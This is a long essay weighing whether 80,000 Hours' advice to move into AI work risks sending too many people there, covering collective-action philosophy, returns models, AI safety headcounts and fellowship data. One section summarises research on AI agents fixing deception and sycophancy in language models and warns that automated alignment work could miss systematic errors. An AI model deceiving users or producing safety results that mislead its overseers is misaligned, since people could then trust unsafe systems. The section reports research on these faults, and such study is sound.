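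Revised advice takes time to reach people, though. From 2022 to 2024, 80,000 Hours gave away almost 123,000 books, which it can't update. Even a reader who sees the new advice may already have resigned from her job or be halfway through a degree.

### Earning to give and the talent gap

80,000 Hours has already seen readers turn a message about the margin into a general rule. It originally promoted earning to give because the charities it favoured were short of money. Its *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) reported that 39 of the 107 people who had made significant changes to their plans were pursuing this path. Those 39 expected to donate more than £2.5 million over the next three years and attributed £700,000 of it to 80,000 Hours. The other 68 had chosen something else, but many outsiders came to believe that effective altruism was more or less just earning to give.

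To correct this, 80,000 Hours began to emphasise direct work and to talk about "talent gaps", meaning that organisations lacked people more than money. According to *The career and the community*, a 2019 essay, talented people, particularly recent graduates, took the phrase to mean that organisations needed people like them. They applied, found no jobs, and became disillusioned with the movement. One unsuccessful applicant wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that hearing about talent gaps had led them to expect that any generally capable person would find a job fairly easily.

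Todd had tried to clear this up the previous November. He wrote that the gaps were in specific skills and that "skill bottlenecks" was a better name. A bottleneck didn't mean it was easy to get hired, and some of the most important ones were in government and universities. His clarification came after the confusion had spread, and it helped less than 80,000 Hours might have hoped. The organisation also considered giving careers advice about a wider range of jobs, but decided it would achieve more by helping fewer people into the roles that were hardest to fill.

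The essay predicted that the phrase "skills-constrained" would mislead people in turn, by encouraging them to neglect the contacts and credentials that also make people influential. It noted that 80,000 Hours often answered complaints by pointing to places where it had said the right thing. The essay took no position on whether those replies were accurate, but argued that "saying only true things is not sufficient for causing good outcomes".

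Its explanation was largely social. Younger members admired the people at effective altruist organisations who gave out money and advice, and wanted to stay in their circle. Each organisation had a reason to encourage as many applications as possible. The large number of applicants made the jobs look like an obviously good choice, and the many rejections added to their prestige. The author had once believed, mostly because of other students, that getting into AI safety would be easy, but couldn't recall any 80,000 Hours article that said so.

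The essay doesn't count disappointed applicants, and the author admitted that many of its claims were unsubstantiated. But the author's case suggests that readers pass on a simpler message than the one they read, which an adviser can't prevent just by adding qualifications to the original.

The episode also shows that the model understates the loss from overshooting, because it assumes that everyone who moves into AI finds work there. In reality, an organisation with ten vacancies hires ten people however many apply. If twenty people leave the other field and only ten find posts, the split is 80/10 with ten people doing neither kind of work, and the total is 21.05 instead of 22.14. Those ten can go back if their old jobs still exist. In mid-2025, the number of suitable roles was the main limit on how many candidate lists the 80,000 Hours headhunters could usefully deliver.

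80,000 Hours did change its advice, but about eight years passed between the first talks about earning to give and the complaints about talent gaps. An adviser who expects AGI within a decade may not have time for another correction that slow.

### Parfit on what people do together

If each reader makes a good decision and the combined result is bad, it isn't obvious that anybody has made a mistake. The philosopher Derek Parfit discusses problems of this kind in a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and part of it supports the defenders. He imagines a hundred miners trapped by rising water. Four people standing on a platform can raise the lift and save them all. A fifth person could join them, or could go elsewhere and save ten others alone. If the five divide the credit for the miners equally, the fifth appears to save twenty people by joining. But the other four would have saved the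 miners without her, so if she joins them, ten people die needlessly. Parfit uses marginal reasoning to conclude that she should ignore her share of the credit and choose the act that would leave people best off.

He then argues that considering only the effects of single acts is a mistake. If two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him, neither shot makes a difference given the other. Both people still act wrongly, because together they kill him.

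In most overshooting, unlike the case of the two shots, each person's move does slight harm given what the others do. If twenty people move into AI from a 70/30 split, any one of them could have raised the total from 22.14 to 22.18 by staying where she was. Marginal reasoning with the right figures therefore already counts against every move, but the twenty people lacked information about one another.

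The comparison is closer when a team needs a minimum number of people, like the campaign against factory farming that achieves nothing with fewer than five staff. Suppose it achieves 50 units of good with all five, and each of them would add 4 in AI. If all five leave at once, each can truthfully say that the campaign would have closed even if she had stayed, and that her move gained 4. Together, their moves add 20 units in AI but lose the 50 from the campaign.

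Parfit says that people in this position should ask whether they belong to a group that could have done better, and whether they could have persuaded it to. One campaigner could perhaps persuade four colleagues to stay, but a reader of a careers website can't persuade thousands of strangers, so she has done nothing wrong by Parfit's test. The adviser can reach all of them, so Parfit's demand applies mostly to the adviser.

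Parfit also explains when a group has become too large. In his example, a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart that will go to wounded men in the desert. If the cart is already full, someone who arrives with another pint has no moral reason to add it, because it would only make a pint overflow. The people who poured before her still acted well, since they had no reason to expect her. What each person should do depends on what she has reason to believe, and most people considering AI work need someone to tell them how many more people the field needs.

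A defender can accept all of this. Publishing an article is a single act by the adviser, and under Parfit's rule for single acts, she must count all its consequences, including every career move it causes. She needs no special principle about groups, but she needs to forecast how many people will respond. The defender can also reply that the AI field is far from full, an empirical claim that Parfit's argument can't settle.

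### Dietz and the community's own obligations

Dietz (2019) goes further in *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations*, arguing that the community has its own obligation. He adapts Donald Regan's case of Whiff and Poof to two donors. Each can lift one person out of poverty by giving to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to very poor people, or can give to a campaign to remove immigration restrictions. The campaign will lift millions out of poverty if both donors support it, but a single donation to it achieves nothing. If both give to GiveDirectly, neither could have done better by switching alone.

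Dietz concludes that effective altruism is right that each person should do the most good she can, but incomplete because the group should also do the most good it can together. Regan had already argued that these two aims don't conflict. In the model, once people are at the best split of 80/20, nobody could raise the total by moving, so a community that aimed for that split wouldn't be asking any member to do less good.

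Some philosophers hold that only organised groups can have obligations, since a random crowd can't make decisions. Dietz thinks that effective altruist organisations plausibly meet this standard, and that the community as a whole may meet a looser one, because its members share values and often work together. The claim about organisations is enough to apply his argument to 80,000 Hours, but the claim about the community is harder to extend to all of 80,000 Hours' readers, many of whom have never been to a meeting and wouldn't call themselves effective altruists.

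Defenders can object that an obligation on the group changes nothing in practice, because groups act only through their members. If each donor knows that the other will choose GiveDirectly, each will still choose it. Dietz answers that people can use team reasoning, in which someone does something because it is her part in the best plan for the group. She can be cautious and do her part only if she expects the others to do theirs. He admits that this is only a sketch, and that it is hard to know whether effective altruists are actually missing any chance to do more good as a group. Defenders can also say that effective altruism is a social movement and was never meant to be a complete moral theory, so it needn't include an account of groups' obligations.

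Replying to Dietz, Broi (2019) suggests in *Effective altruism and systemic change* that critics should pay less attention to the movement's core principles and more to its methods in practice. For careers advice, that means looking at the ranking of problems. An adviser who ranks problems by how much one more person could achieve could also publish how many more people she thinks each field can take, and lower that number as people start training.

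To do that, she would need to hear from readers before they appeared in any count of employees. Collins (2019) argues in *Beyond individualism* that individuals have a duty to signal their willingness to coordinate with others when they could do more good together. A reader could do this simply by telling the adviser when they leave their job to retrain. If the first ten people in the training example had done so, the second ten could have stayed in their jobs.

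## How far returns to AI work have fallen

An adviser needs to know both how many people are about to enter AI work and how much each arrival lowers the value of the next. The first reply supports going into AI work only while the next person would add more there than elsewhere. That could stay true for decades or only a few years, depending on how quickly the field grows and how steeply its returns fall.

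### How long a lead lasts

Suppose x people working on a problem produce k ln x units of good, where k is larger for problems that are bigger or easier to solve. Each doubling of the number of people then achieves the same amount, as in 80,000 Hours' old definition of solvability. The next person adds about k/x, the derivative. If AI has 1,000 people and the next one would add ten times what she would add in another field, that advantage disappears when AI has 10,000 people.

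| Yearly growth of the AI field | Years to lose a threefold lead | Years to lose a tenfold lead | Years to lose a hundredfold lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 5.8 | 12.1 | 24.2 |
| 25% | 4.9 | 10.3 | 20.6 |
| 40% | 3.3 | 6.8 | 13.7 |
| 100% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

A hundredfold lead lasts only twice as long as a tenfold one. Even a thousandfold lead, the top of the range that 80,000 Hours gives for its most pressing problems, would last about 31 years if the field grew 25% a year and about ten years if it doubled every year.

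These figures assume that the rival field stays the same size. If it grew by 5% a year while AI grew by 25%, a tenfold lead would last about 13 years instead of ten. The lead shrinks faster if AI recruits from the rival field. If AI grew from 1,000 people to 2,000 by taking half of a rival field's 2,000 workers, the value of the next person would halve in AI and double in the rival field, so a tenfold lead would fall to 2.5-fold.

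The figures also assume that the problem stays the same, which keeps k constant. 80,000 Hours' job-board manager in effect claimed that k had risen when he wrote in 2026 that the impact of AI work had grown dramatically relative to other causes. If k doubles, the field can double in size without reducing the value that the next person adds.

The shape of the curve matters as much as the growth rate. 80,000 Hours expects the first $10 million spent on AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, to have more impact than an increase from $100 million to $110 million. On the logarithmic curve, going from $10 million to $20 million achieves about seven times as much as that later increase. But the model of 100 people used square roots, which make returns fall more slowly. With square-root returns, a tenfold lead lasts until the field has grown a hundredfold, which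 takes about 21 years at 25% a year. An adviser can't determine from headcounts which curve is right, because she would need to know what successive groups of researchers achieved.

### How many people work on AI safety

A forum writer looked through the websites of about 115 organisations in September 2025 and estimated that they had the equivalent of 1,100 people working full-time on AI safety, 600 of them on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and other work. The writer's estimate for 2022 was 400. On the logarithmic curve, this growth cuts the value of the next person to 36% of what it was, so a tenfold lead in 2022 would be less than fourfold by 2025.

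The estimate of 40% growth a year is probably too high, because the later search also found organisations that the earlier one had missed. When the writer reconstructed the technical field's history from the newer list, workforce growth came to 21% a year. Non-technical work apparently grew faster, from 100 people to 500 in three years, which on the same curve would cut the next person's value there to a fifth. But 75 of those 500 worked at the European AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute, neither of which existed in 2022. Policy experts had more to do once governments set up offices to regulate and test AI, so k can hardly have stayed constant.

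The total is uncertain too. An academic replied that many people do safety research outside safety organisations, and that the forum writer had undercounted the academic's own research centre. A researcher at a Cambridge institute thought that only about a quarter of the 25 people counted there worked on the relevant risks. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column, made a separate rough estimate for AI companies and concluded that their safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, gives the figure as about 373 of more than 11,000 employees at four companies, with roughly 200 of the 373 at OpenAI. The forum writer had counted 25 at OpenAI. The two estimates are six months apart, but most of that gap must come from different definitions of safety staff.

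An undercount doesn't affect the test if it misses the same proportion of people every year, because the lead depends only on the growth factor. Olson's comparison raises a different difficulty, which is that the other 97% of those employees may be making the problem larger. If the problem grows as fast as the number of safety staff, k rises with x, and the next safety worker may be worth as much as the last.

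The number of people in training suggests much faster growth. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reviewed what organisations had published about hiring and expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026 alone, about twice the workforce in the 2025 count. At MATS, one of the best-known fellowships, 80% of participants from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. If 80% of 2,000 new fellows did the same, the counted workforce would grow from 1,100 to 2,700, and the next person's value would fall by about 60% in a year. Zurek doubts that other programmes place as many people as MATS, and some fellows may attend two programmes or already have jobs in the field. Still, an adviser who assumed growth of 21% could be badly underestimating it.

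### Hundreds of applicants for one job

Applications have multiplied as well. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022. In summer 2026 it made offers to 5.7% (126 of 2,203), according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). Some programmes are easier to get into. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* puts the chance of getting into SPAR, a part-time online programme, at about 20% in autumn 2025 for people who applied to several projects. Competition for jobs can be fiercer than for MATS. In interviews for *New talent is coming to AI safety*, one organisation said it had received 670 applications for a single post.

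Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, wrote that each new role seemed to attract hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials, and asked how to reconcile such numbers with the claim that the field is neglected. He thought organisations seemed to already have the people they really needed.

His inference confuses the value of one more person doing the work, which the formula k/x gives, with the value of one more applicant, who may be rejected. Suppose a programme has ten places, and that its tenth-best applicant would produce 60 units of good and the next three 59, 58 and 57. Another applicant who would produce 50 adds nothing, because she won't get in. One who would produce 62 adds 2, and one who would produce 100 adds 40, in each case plus whatever good the person she displaces does instead. A mentor who can supervise three more people adds 174, even if she does no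 research of her own. When there is a long queue, the typical extra applicant therefore adds little, but the strongest new applicants and extra mentors can still add a great deal.

There is good evidence that mentors are scarce. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. They said there were many talented juniors but too few senior researchers to supervise them. Even organisations with money could take on only a few juniors per senior researcher before quality fell, so they hired people who needed almost no supervision. These are interviewees' impressions, not measurements, and MATS, which trains juniors, has an interest in the subject. MATS accepted only 27% of the mentors who applied for its winter 2026 programme, so the shortage must be of suitable mentors, or of room for them, rather than of volunteers. MATS (2026) has since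 moved to three fellowships a year to train more people.

Competition for places in the summer 2026 MATS program seems to have been less intense than 2,203 applications for 126 offers suggests. Mentors ranked only 189 applicants as people they might take, or three for every two offers. But that figure may understate the number of suitable applicants, because MATS had used automated scoring to remove more than half the applicants before mentors saw them, and mentors may have stopped ranking once they had enough names.

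Some places stay empty despite the many applicants. Zurek found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that some posts stayed open for months and that some employers would rather leave a job unfilled than risk hiring the wrong person. Most of its interviewees were experienced professionals trying to enter the field, who have reason to think employers too cautious, but some employers' accounts support theirs. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates in a round who seemed ready to advance. At another organisation, people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. One more good applicant is worth very little to the first employer. The second might gain a lot from someone who can do the job, but more applicants with impressive CVs won't necessarily help.

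Shortages differ by role, so an average for the whole field can mislead. Ryan Kidd of MATS thinks growth depends on founders, grantmakers and people who build the field by recruiting and training others, and that a shortage of them has made the job market highly elite. According to Zurek, 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year to AI safety work, and they leave promising projects unfunded because they lack time to assess them. Even if 60 grantmakers distributed only $200 million a year, each would handle more than $3 million. An extra grantmaker can create jobs for many researchers, which an extra researcher usually can't. But the value of an extra grantmaker also falls as more are hired. The funder Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year. On the logarithmic curve, that would cut the value of the next one to 40% of what it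 was, unless the money to be spent grew as well.

Strong competition for jobs also doesn't count against AI work unless it is worse there than in other causes. *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* makes the same complaint about effective altruism in general, and describes a woman who had worked at one of the movement's leading organisations for eight years and was struggling to find her next job. If malaria and animal charities also turn away hundreds of capable people, an applicant who can't get into AI work may not be badly needed there either. A fair comparison would be between what the strongest candidate rejected by an AI organisation and the strongest one rejected by a malaria charity could each have achieved in the job.

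### The ideal split

In 2018, 80,000 Hours published a rough ideal split for the community, which can be compared with these headcounts. The table applies the shares to 3,000 dedicated members, a number the article uses elsewhere as an illustration.

| Kind of area | Ideal share | People out of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The most effective area | 40% | 1,200 |
| The next one or two | 23% | 690 |
| Research on which problems to prioritise | 12% | 360 |
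| Neglected areas that might become top priorities | 15% | 450 |
| Areas with a high chance of success | 10% | 300 |

Whether the community has nearly enough people in AI depends on how many members it has and how many AI workers come from it. If AI is the top area, a critic might conclude that it does, because the 1,100 people in the 2025 count are close to 1,200. But 1,100 people would be only 11% of a community of 10,000. If half of them had never had anything to do with effective altruism, the rest would make up 18% of a community of 3,000, or less than 6% of one of 10,000. To say whether too many members work in AI, someone would have to ask them where they work.

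80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) is the fullest breakdown by cause here, though it is old. It found that global health received 44% of the community's funding but only 6% of its people. If global health belongs among the areas with a high chance of success, it was already slightly short of people by the 2018 ideal and had far more than its share of the money. Combining money and people into one total requires a price for labour. 80,000 Hours guessed $100,000 for a year's work but warned that this could be wrong by a factor of ten. Among the community leaders it surveyed, the median ideal share of funding for broad work on the long-term future was 10%, compared with the 1% it actually received.

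The more experimental categories probably had too few people as well. 80,000 Hours thought that between 5% and 30% of the community's resources should go to gaining information, by research or by trying new approaches, and guessed that the actual share of people was below that range. Many of its advisers guessed that 5–20% of resources should go to problems the community had mostly ignored, which was also more than those problems received. 80,000 Hours' decision to stop almost all new research on careers outside AI makes these shortfalls harder to correct.

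None of these comparisons is strong evidence. Each share has a margin of error of at least ten percentage points, so anything from 30% to 50% in AI would be consistent with the ideal. 80,000 Hours also assumed that every area could absorb a similar amount of extra resources. If returns fall faster in one area, as they might in AI while mentors are scarce, that area should get less. If people disagree about which problems matter most, they should spread out further across areas.

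The split is also hard to reconcile with very large differences between causes. With logarithmic returns, the total is highest when k/x is the same in every field, so each field should get people in proportion to its k. Giving one area 40% and another 10% is then right if k is four times as large in the first. If k were a hundred times as large in AI as in its only rival, the best split would put 99% of people in AI. A defender who believes the gap is that large has to justify 80,000 Hours' split by the organisation's other reasons for spreading people out, unless she thinks AI looks that much better only because so few people work on it now.

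### When AI systems do the research

All of this assumes that only humans work in the field. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do part of the job. They studied ten faults in language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed ways to retrain a small model, and tried them out. Each attempt took about half an hour of training on one chip. The agents saw their scores on several standard tests and kept improving their methods for up to 48 hours.

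The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $128, not counting the chips, while one eight-hour human proposal costs $1,200.

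Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct contest. The humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, and taking the best favours lucky attempts. A second experiment is better evidence of what another human adds. The team gave 30 new runs an experienced researcher's idea to start from and let 30 others choose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. The human ideas apparently added nothing at that stage, although all the agents had read papers that humans wrote.

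The effect on the value of the next human depends on whether agents replace people or complement them. Suppose 100 humans work alongside agents that do as much as another 100 humans, and the agents' output then grows to that of 400. If agents and humans do the same work, with logarithmic returns, the field has in effect grown from 200 workers to 500, and the next human adds only 40% as much as before. If they are complements, and total output is the square root of the product of human and agent labour, the next human adds twice as much as before, because there is four times as much agent labour per human.

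In the kind of work Chen and colleagues tested, AI agents seem to replace people who propose and try out fixes. But the agents needed someone to choose or build the tests, because without a test they have nothing to improve. The team envisages humans doing that and refining the best methods afterwards, so people who can recognise and measure a new fault may become more valuable. The team also suggests training AI systems to predict new faults and write tests for them, however, and if that works, this advantage may not last long.

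The experiment didn't cover most of the difficult work. The ten faults were already well known and measurable, the training runs were short, and the researchers may not have been the strongest in the field. Harder faults may appear only when a system works for days, which makes each trial slow. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that alignment research includes important tasks with no clear test of success, and that automated research on them could contain systematic errors which neither humans nor agents notice (*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, 2026). People would then believe a system was safe when it wasn't. Someone who can find such errors is therefore extremely valuable, but an extra reviewer who would also miss them adds little beyond unwarranted confidence.

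In the MATS interviews, employers said that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than juniors, who often accept bad code without noticing. Within two to five years, the employers expected to need fewer juniors to run experiments and more people who can choose promising questions and judge what AI systems produce. Someone who leaves a malaria charity to spend two years learning to run experiments could therefore qualify just as demand for that skill falls.

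## Whether people really sort themselves by comparative advantage

Defenders who appeal to comparative advantage predict that people who would do more good outside AI will notice this and work elsewhere. This requires enough such people to make a difference, and some way for them to learn that they would do more good elsewhere.

### The gap between causes and the spread in fit

If one unit of AI work does k times as much good as one unit of other work, someone judging by her own numbers should stay out of AI only if she would be more than k times as productive elsewhere. The value of k depends on the alternative. 80,000 Hours' range of 100 to 1,000 compares its top problems with causes such as education in rich countries, but critics mostly worry about malaria and farm animals. 80,000 Hours' *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver of your impact* divides the gap into two steps.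 Someone working on global poverty might do 10 to 100 times as much good as someone working on a typical social issue in a rich country, and someone working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) might do 10 to 100 times as much again. So if AI is a typical existential risk, k is between 10 and 100 for a person choosing between AI and malaria.

People's fit for different jobs can vary by as much. 80,000 Hours says that someone may well have 100 times the impact in an opportunity that suits them better. It once advised a person choosing between a senior post in international development policy and an entry-level job in emerging technology policy. It thought the person could contribute about 100 times as much in the senior post, which also suited them better, and recommended development over AI. If k were 50, the senior post would do twice as much good as the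 entry-level job.

Much of that factor of 100 presumably came from the seniority of the post. Differences between people doing the same job are usually smaller. According to 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), the top 10% of workers in many regular jobs produce about a quarter of the output, or 2.5 times the average each. The top 1% produce only three or four times the average. Differences are larger in research and entrepreneurship. 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* quotes a study in which the top 10% of contributors in a field produced about half the work, or five times the average each.

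A rough model can use these figures to estimate the share of people who would do more good outside AI. In the model, productivity in each field follows a log-normal distribution, in which a few people produce far more than the rest, and being good at AI work is unrelated to being good at other work. The top 10% are assumed to produce a quarter of the output in ordinary jobs and half in jobs where productivity is highly unequal. The table gives the estimates.

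| Lead of AI work (k) | Ordinary jobs | Highly unequal jobs | Ordinary jobs, judged in advance | Highly unequal jobs, judged in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 35% | 2% | 17% |
| 5 | 3% | 19% | under 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 10% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 0.6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The last two columns allow for people not knowing how productive they will be before they start. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* reports that even the best selection methods, such as structured interviews, correlate only about 0.4 with job performance. If people can predict their own performance no better than that, almost nobody has good reason to think they would be ten times as productive outside AI.

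Some people do know more. For example, high-school scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad predict later publications, and 80,000 Hours thinks a scientist who moves from a field where she is at the 80th percentile to one where she is at the 95th could expect several times the output. But the model also overstates the case for the second reply, because people who are good at one kind of work are often good at others. If the two abilities had a correlation of 0.5, the 10% in the table would fall to under 4%.

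80,000 Hours suggests that perhaps 50% of the community should work on the top issues, 30% on secondary issues, and 20% across 30 or more other areas. Differences in fit can't produce that split while AI work is worth ten times as much as other work. In the model, half of all people would do more good elsewhere only if the two were worth the same, so diminishing returns would have to shrink AI's lead first. Once the next unit of AI work is worth only twice as much as other work, between a fifth and a third of people would do more good elsewhere, and it becomes important to know who they are.

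The model also leaves out the chance of rejection. Suppose a manager at a malaria charity would do ten times as much good in an AI post but has only a 5% chance of getting one. If she has to resign and retrain before she can apply, and would achieve nothing if she failed, trying would do half as much good on average as staying. If she can apply while keeping her job, she loses only a few evenings, so she should apply despite the low odds.

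### The case for moving almost everyone

One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum accepted the implication of a large k and argued that most longtermists, who think most of what matters morally lies in the future, should work on AI if they want to put impact first. Advanced AI could end human history or greatly speed up the growth of whatever people value, and the writer thought no other cause had such large effects in both directions. Even with diminishing returns, the writer expected AI to stay well ahead of the next cause. The writer also thought poor fit would rarely be a good excuse, because the field needs project managers, fundraisers, politicians, psychologists, designers and even novelists.

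Benjamin Todd has made a similar point about the range of work. Qureshi quoted him in May 2026 as saying that people used to equate AI with the alignment problem and assume only technical researchers could help, but that he expects AI to transform every aspect of society. If he is right, fewer people can say they have nothing to offer.

But a wider definition of AI work makes a single value of k less plausible. An estimate based on the best safety research may not apply to a novelist who writes about AI. She needs to compare the good her novel would do with the good she would do in her present job, and the average for the whole field is a poor guide to that comparison.

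The writer's conclusion also depends on how quickly returns fall. In the comments, the writer estimated that 95% of longtermists should work on AI, assuming that each of the first few thousand people would add as much as the one before. If returns were logarithmic instead, the value of adding one more person would fall by two thirds as the field grew from 1,000 people to 3,000.

The writer thinks even most longtermists with a biology background should work on AI, while 80,000 Hours often encourages people with that background to work on pandemics. They disagree partly about how much greater the risk from AI is. The writer cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that AI is three times as likely as biological risks to cause human extinction, but thinks Ord greatly overestimates the biological risks. If a threefold difference in risk meant that an additional worker would typically do three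 times as much good in AI, between 10% and 27% of people in the model would still do more good in biology, and trained biologists would be more likely than most to be among them.

*Taking prioritisation within EA seriously* claims that more than half of effective altruists overvalue personal fit and prior experience when deciding what to work on. If so, more people are wrongly staying in familiar work than the second reply suggests. But the post also advises people to compare their own options in detail rather than defer to others or rely on a very general ranking of causes, so it doesn't support moving into AI just because AI is at the top of a list.

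### What wages do, and what might replace them

In an ordinary market, wages can put people in the right jobs without anyone planning it. With one post in each field, Ana and Ben produced the most when Ana worked in biosecurity (9 units, against 10 in AI) and Ben worked in AI (8 units, against 3 in biosecurity). Suppose a unit is worth $10,000 to either employer, and Ana's salary is $40,000 higher than Ben's. The AI employer would get only $20,000 more output from Ana than from Ben, so it hires Ben. The biosecurity employer would get $60,000 more, so it hires Ana. Any pay difference between $20,000 and $60,000 has the same result, and neither employer needs to know that the other has a vacancy.

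If everyone earns the same salary, both employers prefer Ana. She takes the AI job because she would do more good there, and Ben gets the biosecurity job. Both workers and both employers have chosen sensibly, but Ana and Ben together produce 13 units instead of 17.

Because salaries don't track impact, 80,000 Hours suggests using donations as a rough measure instead. An applicant can ask each employer what donation they would accept in place of hiring her, and what they would accept in place of hiring the next-best candidate. As a first pass, 80,000 Hours suggests she take the job where the difference is largest.

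The method works for Ana, who goes into biosecurity because the biosecurity organisation would give up $60,000 more for her than for Ben, while the AI organisation would give up only $20,000 more. But 80,000 Hours also tells people to adjust for the good each organisation does per dollar. If a dollar did four times as much good at the AI organisation, its $20,000 would count as $80,000 and Ana should go there instead. So she still needs to know how the causes compare. She also needs honest answers from both employers.

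80,000 Hours says that hiring managers already coordinate to some degree, because they don't want to hire someone who could have far more impact in another job. Such a manager might turn Ana away from an AI job, provided he knows about the biosecurity vacancy.

When 80,000 Hours published this advice, it was surveying organisations every year about the skills they needed most. It had not yet surveyed the skills that people in the community already had, but hoped that the 2019 survey of effective altruists would do so. From the survey of organisations alone, a reader can learn that they need managers, but not whether many other readers would be better managers.

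Shortages can also end before anyone has trained to fill them. One forum commenter recalled that the community had been short of web developers, then AI strategy researchers, then operations staff. Another described someone who takes an operations job because the community needs it. A better operations manager joins later, but by then the first person can't easily switch to research. This second commenter concluded that people should compare themselves with future members as well as current ones. 80,000 Hours expects a growing community to become more like the general population, so it suggests leaning towards skills that are rare in that population.

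A job board reaches far more people than an employer can talk to. 80,000 Hours says its board published 5,498 vacancies in 2024 and received about 960,000 clicks. But someone reading a vacancy can't tell how good the next applicant would be or what that applicant would do if rejected. In late 2025, 80,000 Hours launched a test version of a portal that recommends jobs to individual users. If the portal considers each user separately and recommends the job where that user would do the most good, it will send both Ana and Ben to AI. To do better, it would have to compare users with one another as well as with the vacancies.

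A human adviser can make that comparison if she talks to both people. 80,000 Hours had four advisers at the end of 2025. They had started offering calls to talented people who might contribute to AI safety soon, which makes them more likely to meet Ben. They are less likely to meet people who could leave another cause to work in AI in Ana's place, or people who could fill the job she leaves.

### Comparing oneself with the wrong people

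People without prices to guide them often compare themselves with their friends, which can mislead them. The forum post about the biologist and the less experienced activist points out that effective altruists tend to spend time with people like themselves. Someone who is good at starting projects may have friends who all start projects too. She might conclude that the community has plenty of founders when it could be very short of them.

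The same mistake can keep good people out of AI. A student who ranks tenth of twenty in a machine-learning laboratory, but would rank in the top 5% of the whole community, may compare herself with the laboratory and decide that AI isn't her comparative advantage. A philosophy student who is the best programmer among his friends may decide that AI is his. The two could end up in each other's fields, even though both tried to follow the advice.

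80,000 Hours recommends surveys over gut impressions for this reason. It also notes that many people belong to more than one community, such as effective altruism and AI safety. Ideally, they would compare themselves with both, giving more weight to the community whose aims they share and whose members respond more to their choices. This is hard for someone who knows thirty people in one and five in the other. In the 2024 survey of effective altruists, respondents most often named "personal connections" among the biggest influences on their ability to do good. Friends can pass on useful information about vacancies, but it is also easiest to make misleading comparisons with them.

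The right comparison group can also extend beyond the effective altruism community. Someone who would be the community's best economist may add little at a large international organisation that can already choose from plenty of good development economists.

### Beliefs sort people too

Even people who know their comparative advantage may not want to follow it. The same forum post describes two hypothetical people. Allison has a doctorate in machine learning and a background in policy but cares most about animals. Bettina is an economist and former animal activist who now thinks AI matters far more. Allison would probably do much better work on AI, and Bettina on factory farming, so both causes would benefit if they swapped.

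The writer had heard little disagreement with this in theory, but thought such swaps were too rare. People won't work on a cause they consider second best because they don't expect others to do the same. The writer proposed that the community admire those who do, and that donors could make up for a move by giving to the cause that loses a worker. A direct swap would be harder, because Allison and Bettina would have to find each other and move at about the same time.

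One commenter thought AI was the bigger risk but chose biosecurity because of his comparative advantage. He expected trades between similar causes to be easier. Biosecurity and AI safety both protect the long-term future, so he could still feel he was doing something very good by his own standards. When he worked in public health, he valued the work but struggled considerably with motivation. He thought someone who traded places with an animal advocate would have the same trouble.

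This is a problem for the second reply because an adviser who persuades readers that AI matters most also changes what they want to work on. Allison might move into AI and do well there. Bettina has already been persuaded and would now find it harder to go back to animal work, even though she would be more useful there.

### Who advises people on other careers

Someone who decides against working on AI still has to find a better alternative, and 80,000 Hours offers little new research to help her. When it announced its 2025 strategy, 80,000 Hours saw room for new projects, such as an organisation that advised on biosecurity and nuclear careers unconnected with AI. It still has views on how the other causes compare, but warns that they rest mainly on past research and probably won't stay current. As those views go out of date, its estimate of k does too, because k depends on the value of work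 in other causes as well as in AI.

Before the job-board cuts of July 2026, 80,000 Hours had already raised its bar for jobs outside AI and was spending somewhat less time on them. It relied more on outside evaluators and said it might miss less established organisations. One good employee would often make the most difference at a small new charity, so readers may have lost some of the best alternatives to AI jobs first.

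Other advisers have grown since then. Probably Good brought back its individual advice in 2025 for people at every career stage and across a range of causes (*Relaunching our 1-1 career advising service*). By November, it had roughly doubled its capacity and was developing group workshops, according to *Scaling our one-on-one career advising* (2025). Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, funded the expansion.

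About a year and a half after receiving that grant in late 2024, Probably Good said it had helped more than 85 people move into impactful careers, 17 times as many as in its previous evaluation period, which implies about five in that period. It also said more than 190 people had changed their career plans. The highlights don't include a breakdown by cause, so they can't show whether Probably Good is filling the gap that 80,000 Hours left. One reader said that FarmKind, which raises money for farmed-animal charities, had found its first employee through Probably Good. Another asked how Probably Good separates the moves it caused from those that would have happened anyway.

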